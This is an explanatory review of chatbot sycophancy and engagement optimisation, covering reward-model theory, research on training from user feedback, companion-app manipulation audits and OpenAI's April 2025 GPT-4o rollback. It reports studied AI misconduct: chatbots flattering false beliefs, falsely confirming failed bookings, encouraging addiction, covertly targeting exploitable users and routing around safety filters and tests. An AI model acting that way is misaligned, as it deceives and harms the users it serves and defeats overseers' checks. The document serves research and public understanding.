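Raters who prefer agreement may find a supportive reply kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also hold the same misconception as the user and mark a correction as wrong. Because of this second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button. They report no experiment testing this.

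### Picking the best of N replies

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by showing the user the highest-scoring of $N$ drafts from the starting model, much as Google did with LaMDA. Let $A$ be 1 for an endorsing reply and 0 for a correcting one, and let $U$ be the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Then the share of endorsing replies changes by

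$$p_N - p = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

The covariance is positive when endorsing replies tend to rank near the top, and a larger $N$ puts more weight on the very top. Only the ranking matters, so if every endorsement outranks every correction, however small the margin, the user sees a correction only when all the drafts are corrections. With four drafts, each with a 30% chance of endorsing the user's view, the user then sees an endorsement $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ of the time. If every correction outranks every endorsement, the figure is $0.3^4$, or less than 1%.

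Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions containing a misleading hint or an unfounded objection from Sharma and colleagues' published test set, and had a model write 64 replies to each that endorsed the hint or objection and 64 that corrected it. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured the correcting replies on the rest.

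They then sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and had a separate model draft replies. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. This result doesn't support the theory very strongly, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. It mostly confirms that a tilt measured on one model's replies carries over to another's. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

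The 30% to 40% estimate is also uncertain. The researchers produced the two kinds of reply by giving the model different instructions, so the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging tone of the endorsements as much as the agreement. At least one prompt contains no false belief, since the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

### The agreement penalty

If a reward gap causes the increase, a developer can cancel it by subtracting a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level:

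$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(e^2/e^1) = 0.5$. The penalty lowers the reward for an endorsement from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as for a correction, so agreement stays at 30%. Of all the chatbots that satisfy this condition, the penalised one is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The aim is to keep as much as possible of what the ratings taught the model about other things.

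The penalty leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also requires a program that detects agreement, including tacit agreement, and a way to identify false beliefs. A chatbot trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic replies from best-of-N selection.

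### Whether RLHF must produce sycophancy

Some writers regard sycophancy as built into training on human feedback. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that asking "which response is better?" reduces many interdependent values to a single choice. Agreement with the user is a simple surface feature that this choice still captures, so Cheng calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug" and argues that no quantity of preference data will remove it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable consequence of RLHF, but derives it from two conditions: the learner's model of human preferences is too simple, and the feedback favours agreement.

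Cheng cites the amplification theorems in support, but in those theorems the effect of training on sycophancy depends on what raters prefer. If raters favour corrections, training reduces sycophancy, as in the fourth row of the table. If they have no preference, weak optimisation leaves it about the same, though strong optimisation could still change it if a few replies of one kind score very high. Cheng is right that more of the same data won't help, because the bias remains even with the unlimited comparisons the theorems assume. Different data would help, such as ratings by people who can check the facts, and so would a separate reward for accuracy.

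A starting model that almost never endorses false beliefs is also partly protected, because it has little agreement to amplify. If it agrees 1% of the time, the gap and strength in the worked example add less than two percentage points. But at a strength of 10, the same gap raises agreement from 1% to 60%. The protection is also likely to be weaker where people worry most about chatbots' flattery. For example, a model is unlikely to be as certain that a user's business plan is bad as it may be about the capital of France.

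Cheng proposes training instead on what people reject, using explicit prohibitions such as those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. As evidence, Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude shows less sycophancy than models that rely mainly on preferences. Their results hardly support this, because Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions and GPT-4 was the most robust against suggested wrong answers. The claim that RLHF must produce sycophancy therefore seems too strong, although RLHF with ordinary raters and no correction could plausibly increase it on many prompts.

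### Sources other than human approval

A chatbot could be sycophantic even if its raters were unbiased, because other stages of training also contribute. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared Google's PaLM-8B with a version fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, without RLHF. The fine-tuned version repeated the user's opinion 26% more often, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. These models are also old, but two studies from late 2026 followed newer open models through every published stage of training.

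Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions. They separately measured how far a user's claim shifts a model towards another answer and how large a lead the original answer had. The answer changes only if the shift is at least as large as the lead. Training after the base stage made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, so a finished model may change its answer less often but be just as deferential to the user's claim.

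With this measure they found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from an expert professor than from an unreliable stranger. This is roughly what imitation would produce, since an answer stated in a text is often a good clue to what comes next. Giving up a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came mostly from later training. The base models they could measure largely kept their answers, whereas most finished models dropped more than half of their least confident ones. The habit was present after fine-tuning on example replies, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

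Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models. In all nine combinations, the fine-tuned version already scored at least 92% as high as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion questions from 2022, the base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, well above chance. OLMo 3 reached 80% after fine-tuning, 82% after preference training, and 94% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that used no ratings. One of the three tests also counts emotional validation, so it partly measures warmth.

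Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about the same OLMo 3 model. They challenged it once on questions it had answered correctly, and the share of answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In Yang and colleagues' test of pushback, the rate rose only from 61% to 64% during that stage. Yang and colleagues escalated their challenges over four steps, and because the model already gave way most of the time, there may have been less room to detect an increase.

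The increase that Blank and colleagues found didn't come from human approval. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred reply and a very small one the rejected reply. The large model gave way under challenge 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, the figure was 0.6%.

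Yet the pairs did not appear to favour agreement. About 6% of the preferred replies agreed with a stance in the prompt, as did a similar share of the rejected replies. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs out of roughly 260,000 made little difference. Rater bias as Shapira and colleagues define it can't explain this, but their account of amplification may still apply. Direct preference optimisation in effect rewards text for resembling the preferred writer's work more than the rejected writer's, and that resemblance includes a readiness to give way. A reward gap can therefore arise even if nobody favoured agreement. Six related training methods had at least as large an effect, including one that Cheng lists among promising methods based on negative signals.

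This kind of transfer complicates the case against fine-tuning. Commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the open models that Yang and colleagues studied. Sycophancy that appears at the fine-tuning stage may therefore have originated in the human ratings used to train another company's model. The one check that Yang and colleagues made found evidence against this, because a public collection of human preferences scored lower on their internal measure of sycophancy than the fine-tuning data did. However, that is a single dataset, and the companies' own preference data are not public.

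## Training on users' own reactions: experiments from 2023 to 2025

Most of the ratings described so far came from hired workers, who had no personal stake in the conversations they judged. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, researchers trained or steered chatbots using real or simulated user reactions. These experiments come closer to testing Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' own ratings make sycophancy worse.

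### Why companies want the data

Developers pay hired raters for every comparison, whereas users' reactions cost almost nothing and arrive every day. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers have commercial reasons to train on these reactions, because satisfied users use a product more and the reactions could let a model adapt to each person's taste. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators may not share users' priorities. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training in its April 2025 update.

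Researchers disagree about how useful the data are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. Using the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such disappointing results to how researchers score replies. Models that saw the user's feedback fixed the problem more often than models that didn't, but AI judges frequently preferred the reply that left it unfixed. So there are good reasons to learn from users besides commercial ones, although hearts and return visits can't identify the fault in a reply the way a follow-up message can.

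### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its developers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a small second network on records of real conversations to estimate, for any reply $r$,

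$$R(r) = P(\text{the user writes again and does not regenerate } r \mid \text{the conversation so far})$$

Users regenerate a reply by pressing a button that asks for a different one. The developers then used best-of-$N$ selection with four drafts per message, so the reward affected only which draft the user saw, and the chatbot itself did not change.

In a 30-day trial, they gave separate groups of new users this reward, one of its two halves, or no reward model at all. The changes below are relative to having no reward model:

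| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined reward would raise that to about 13. The reward that predicted only whether the user would write again lengthened conversations most but raised retention least, so keeping people in a conversation is partly different from bringing them back. About 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four stars, and selecting for four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length.

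Irvine and colleagues took longer use as a sign that people were enjoying themselves. They didn't measure users' mood or judgement, or analyse what the winning replies contained.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined the content of replies selected to get particular reactions from users. They used 3.1 million replies that Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot had given to members of the public. For each new message, they generated 20 drafts and selected the one predicted to be most likely to get a chosen reaction. When the target was any answer, 24.5% of the selected replies were controversial and 12.5% unfriendly, compared with 17% and 9% for the ordinary chatbot. When the target was a joyful answer of at least five words, the figures were 8.5% and 6%. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the replies selected for joy to the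 ordinary ones, but did not clearly prefer those selected to get any answer. Provocation seems to be one way to get people to write back. A developer who avoids provocation by rewarding happy reactions may make the chatbot more flattering instead. The study didn't measure agreement with false beliefs, so it can't show whether this happened.

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model partly on users' heart reactions. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and added a reward for predicted hearts, weighted at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In a live A/B test, users gave these versions 9.7% and 28% more hearts than a version without the extra reward. The replies became more positive and "bubbly", while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, and under strong optimisation the model began to repeat closing lines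 such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart predictor also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate.

Nie and colleagues ran into a similar problem with Meta's AI characters. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict these ratings learned to favour flattery. The developers decided that such models were unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose training examples. They also found that a reward model's scores can be a misleading guide to engagement. Their reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, an unusually high figure, but use per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test.

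### Retraining on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues asked what happens when a developer retrains the chatbot itself on users' approval, round after round. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Their method was a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs no comparisons between replies. It takes single replies marked good or bad, which is the form in which thumbs arrive, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Each round had four steps:

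1. The chatbot answers simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations for them.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average $\sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the probability the second model gives to rating $k$.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest are dropped.
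4. KTO updates the chatbot, and the next round starts from the updated version.

The researchers trained the chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They never showed it examples of manipulation, so it could come upon harmful replies only by chance among its own drafts. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a problem such as gambling, drinking, smoking or violent anger, said they wanted to give in to it, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and leave out the consequences. One, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed.

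In the booking setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as though the tool hadn't failed.

In the third setting, the chatbot advised users who were undecided about a risky act, such as trying online gambling or skipping their medication. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to play down the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

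In the political setting, users with liberal, conservative, socialist or far-right views asked questions that revealed those views. The model often agreed with them before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly, even with extreme positions.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so it was not limited to one small model. But all of these models date from 2024, and the results don't establish how a current model would respond to the same training.

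### How the chatbot singled out exploitable users

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with some users who rewarded harmful validation and others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still advising the others properly.

A simple calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Let $q$ be the share of exploitable users, $a$ the gain in rating when the chatbot validates one of them, and $b$ the loss when it validates anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell them apart and validates everybody changes its average rating by

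$$qa - (1-q)b$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $a = b = 3$ points, validating every user loses 2.88 points, so training would discourage it. Validating only the exploitable users gains $qa$, or 0.06 points, which is tiny but positive for any share above zero. If the chatbot is unsure whether a user is exploitable, validation raises its expected score when the probability that they are exceeds $b/(a+b)$, which is one half in this example. The result then depends on how well the chatbot can identify exploitable users from the conversation.

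At first, the chatbot received strong cues about which users were exploitable. It saw a short profile of each user, similar to what a commercial product's memory feature provides, and the profiles of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The same trained model gave different advice in response to two almost identical messages when the users' profiles had different character traits.

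Williams and colleagues then weakened the cues, in tests where half the users were exploitable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned this arbitrary link faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another test, there was no profile and the opening messages contained few clues. The chatbot struggled to target exploitable users when it had only one reply, but not when it had two. When the opening messages were identical, it could rely only on how the user responded, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others. So the chatbot doesn't need a profile, but it makes more mistakes without one. Nobody has shown that it could find exploitable users from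 such faint cues if they made up only 2% of users.

### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a common test of toxic language. Scores often did not change after training, even for models trained only on exploitable users. The scores of the model trained with 2% exploitable users were indistinguishable from the starting model's.

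One reason the tests missed the harmful behaviour is that it depended on cues they lacked, as with a backdoor, where a hidden trigger changes what a model does. Another is probably that the tests were designed to catch other problems, such as changed quiz answers and offensive language. A reply that warmly encourages someone to keep gambling can pass such tests. Averages also make detection harder. If a model always treats 2% of users badly, a test on a representative sample of users will show only a 2% failure rate.

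An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training could detect the harm in the therapy and political settings, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two. This check also requires access to the training conversations, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

The chatbot's written reasoning was not a safeguard either. The researchers took a model trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable and had it write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They note that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

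### Two countermeasures and how they backfired

The first countermeasure was to add ordinary safety data, drawn from two public collections of preference data on harmlessness, to every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. The models did score better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

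The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and veto harmful ones, so that a thumbs up for bad advice no longer counted. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed replies as negative examples. These often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting.

The veto backfired in the booking setting. The filter stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to spot, because a customer who decides not to travel has no reason to complain. This happened even though the filter's instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy setting, the filter removed the clearly harmful conversations, but the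 chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones the filter let through.

A stronger judge might do better, and a real company would have more than one filter. But the result casts doubt on whether a separate safety check can cancel the effect of training a model to win users' approval.

### Whether simulated users prove anything

In this experiment, a language model played the users, and the researchers had set it up to reward harm. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, or how often they would bother to rate them. The main objection is that the chatbot only learned what the researchers had asked for. Even so, it was surprising that safety training held up so poorly, that the chatbot sorted users by arbitrary cues, and that the countermeasures failed as they did.

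Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback of this kind. Users may like being agreed with or may not notice what the chatbot has done, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They also cite research on paid human raters, in which training made a model better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right. The booking case doesn't depend on a vulnerable minority, because almost any user would be pleased by a false booking confirmation until they arrived at the airport and found they had no booking.

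Real feedback is much sparser than the simulated feedback, where a model rated every reply. Han and colleagues trained their heart predictor on a million replies, 10% of which had received a heart. If 2% of users were exploitable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, they would have supplied about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts. The predictor was given up to ten turns of conversation before each reply, so it could in principle have learned that such users reward different things, but it is unknown whether 2,000 examples would be enough. The simulated experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such a minority, but not that this has happened in any commercial chatbot.

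### Ratings that come too early

A user who rates a reply within seconds can't take account of what happens weeks later. Suppose $u_0$ is how good a reply feels when the user reads it and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are its effects in the following weeks. The user's interest lies in the total,

$$W = u_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots$$

but the rating depends only on $u_0$. A comforting reply to someone about to start smoking again might be worth 2 points at once and −1 in each of the next five weeks, for a total of −3. A frank reply might cost 1 point at once and bring 1 in each of those weeks, for a total of 4. The comforting reply gets the better rating by 3 points, although the user ends up 7 points worse off. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because every one of them comes too early. This is often called myopia.

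Collecting signals later doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chai's developers checked which users were active after 30 days, but a user who had become dependent by then would probably have counted as a success. A signal has to come late enough and also measure how the user is doing.

Training for long-term results could also encourage gradual manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one trained over many steps could gradually shift a person if that raised engagement. The usual practice of scoring one reply at a time makes this less likely. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation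 more effective.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer field evidence of engagement tactics. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They held 200 short conversations with each app, said goodbye after four exchanges, and checked the reply for six tactics, including suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, and describing an attempt to physically restrain the user.

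| App | Goodbyes answered with one of the tactics |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a fixed list, although the paper's abstract describes them as real farewells. The count also includes mild remarks that a friend might make, such as "You're leaving already?" How often real users meet the tactics depends on how often they say goodbye. They did so in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and more often in long conversations.

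The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. Those who got a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm led to 1.6 messages. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

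Curiosity and anger partly explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. Among 250 participants who received a manipulative reply and kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. These results show that the tactics can keep people chatting after they want to stop, at least briefly. However, another minute and a half of chat is not a psychological injury, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't study the effects of receiving such replies every night for months.

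The results also suggest that a reward model that predicts whether the user will write again, like the one on Chai, would score the "one more thing" reply highly. Complaints and lost customers might discourage the cruder tactics. When 1,137 other people read the same replies, the needy and possessive ones made them more inclined to give up the app, but "one more thing" did not. A company that tracked both conversation length and customer losses could therefore end up keeping "one more thing", the most effective tactic.

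### What training produced and what designers wrote in

The audit can't show why the apps responded as they did, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. A developer may have instructed the chatbot to be clingy, the model may have picked up clingy lines from novels and romantic role-play, or training on engagement may have made such lines more common. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users often write the characters on apps of this kind, so a character may be possessive because its author made it that way.

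Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. It sold no premium extras at the time. Its example fits the idea that commercial incentives influence whether apps use such tactics, but those incentives could act through the developer's instructions as easily as through training.

The experiments with training separate the causes better. On Chai, the groups used the same chatbot and differed only in how the system chose among its drafts, so the reward accounts for the longer conversations. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback in their study, but the tactics arose during training. Carroll and colleagues call a behaviour incentivised if it raises the reward a system receives in training, whether or not anyone wanted it. They add that designers remain responsible for the result, and choosing to reward continued conversation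 is a design decision.

Chai's developers had openly selected replies for keeping users talking, yet in the audit two years later Chai had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five commercial apps. This doesn't fit a simple explanation in which engagement training causes such goodbyes. However, Chai may have changed its models or its reward by then, and its earlier method could only choose among drafts the chatbot had written. The other four apps may also have trained on engagement without publishing it. A company could test whether engagement training has this effect by sending the same goodbye messages to its model from before and after the training, with the character's instructions unchanged.

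## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It then explained in outline why the chatbot's behaviour had changed, which companies seldom do in public. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, and a longer one followed on 2 May. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported what employees had told them. The three accounts largely agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned about flattery beforehand and how certain the cause is.

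### What went into the update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. For the April update, the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

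The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but conceded that they can favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted in Interconnects, shared Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt encourage sycophancy.

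On 2 May, OpenAI said in an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say what that signal rewarded or how much weight it had.

Changes that look harmless individually can together tip training towards flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the total 0.4 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank reply 0.2 points ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, and training then amplifies that lead. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would not see the order flip.

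OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. This would fit the simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot indulged some users and not others based on their profiles.

### Users' approval and testers' doubts

OpenAI narrowed the many candidate versions to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

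Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful.

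Picking a version this way also selects for approval, separately from the training. It resembles best-of-$N$ selection with whole models in place of drafts. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, the most flattering candidate has an advantage whatever rewards the engineers used. The effect could build up over several updates. OpenAI had already recommended an update in its August 2024 release notes because experiments showed that users "tend to prefer" it, while admitting that it couldn't say exactly how the replies differed.

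HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In a milder account, OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. It said some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some thought the model felt "slightly" off. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal review. But the employees describe a fairly exact diagnosis rather than the vague unease that OpenAI's post suggests.

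A sycophancy test might have settled the matter, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had been measuring it since 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of release decisions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that flattered a well-meaning user could pass them.

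OpenAI had favourable figures, but some testers had unfavourable impressions. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and a week later it said this had been the wrong call.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The release notes listed better problem-solving, changes to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes" that made it more proactive. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI published no new benchmark results, saying the improvements were hard to quantify.

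Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a widely shared exchange in which a user jokingly proposed a business selling excrement on a stick, and the model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off medication. These examples show that the model could reply this way, but not how often it did, because some users were baiting it and people tend to share the most striking replies.

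On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI decided to go back to an earlier version. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The Algorithmic Bridge printed some of the removed text, which instructed the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

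Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that new instructions alone couldn't easily fix the problem, because training had built the flattery into the model. But OpenAI wrote that it had changed the instructions to reduce much of the effect quickly. If that worked, part of the behaviour depended on the developer's instructions. Neither of OpenAI's accounts lists the old instruction among the causes.

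### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with more balanced behaviour. This was the late March version, known inside the company as GG. The release notes of 27 March had described that month's GPT-4o as more intuitive and collaborative. Yet Altman had written on the Sunday that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal's reporting, republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, also describes the restored model as sycophantic.

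OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for HH and GG, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In early May 2025, Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* questioned whether the rollback had solved the problem. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argued that people had protested only because GPT-4o was so bad at flattery, and that more skilful flattery would be harder to notice. GG is a plausible example, since it became the default again even though OpenAI's chief executive thought it sycophantic.

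Most users could have used HH for only four or five days. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. After protests, paying users could choose it again until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Although the company may have adjusted the model in the meantime, research on the effects of long use should focus mainly on GG and the other versions of GPT-4o. In a complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), for instance, a Canadian user alleges that he had a normal life until May 2025, when OpenAI had already withdrawn HH.

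Strong emotional responses to ChatGPT also began before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of about 137,000 posts from a large Reddit forum between December 2022 and November 2025, found an earlier rise. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about growing attached to it, began to make up a larger share of the forum soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The study's monitoring method could have detected this increase by October 2024.

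The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o mattered. The researchers allowed each trend line to bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases, so their analysis could only place the turn on one of those dates, and they make no formal causal claim. Forum posts also reflect what people find worth posting about, which can change faster than what they do.

### How far the thumbs signal explains it

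On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. On 2 May it gave a slightly different and more complicated explanation, that several changes had combined to weaken the primary signal. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said that the result was unintended and that "we didn't bake in enough nuance".

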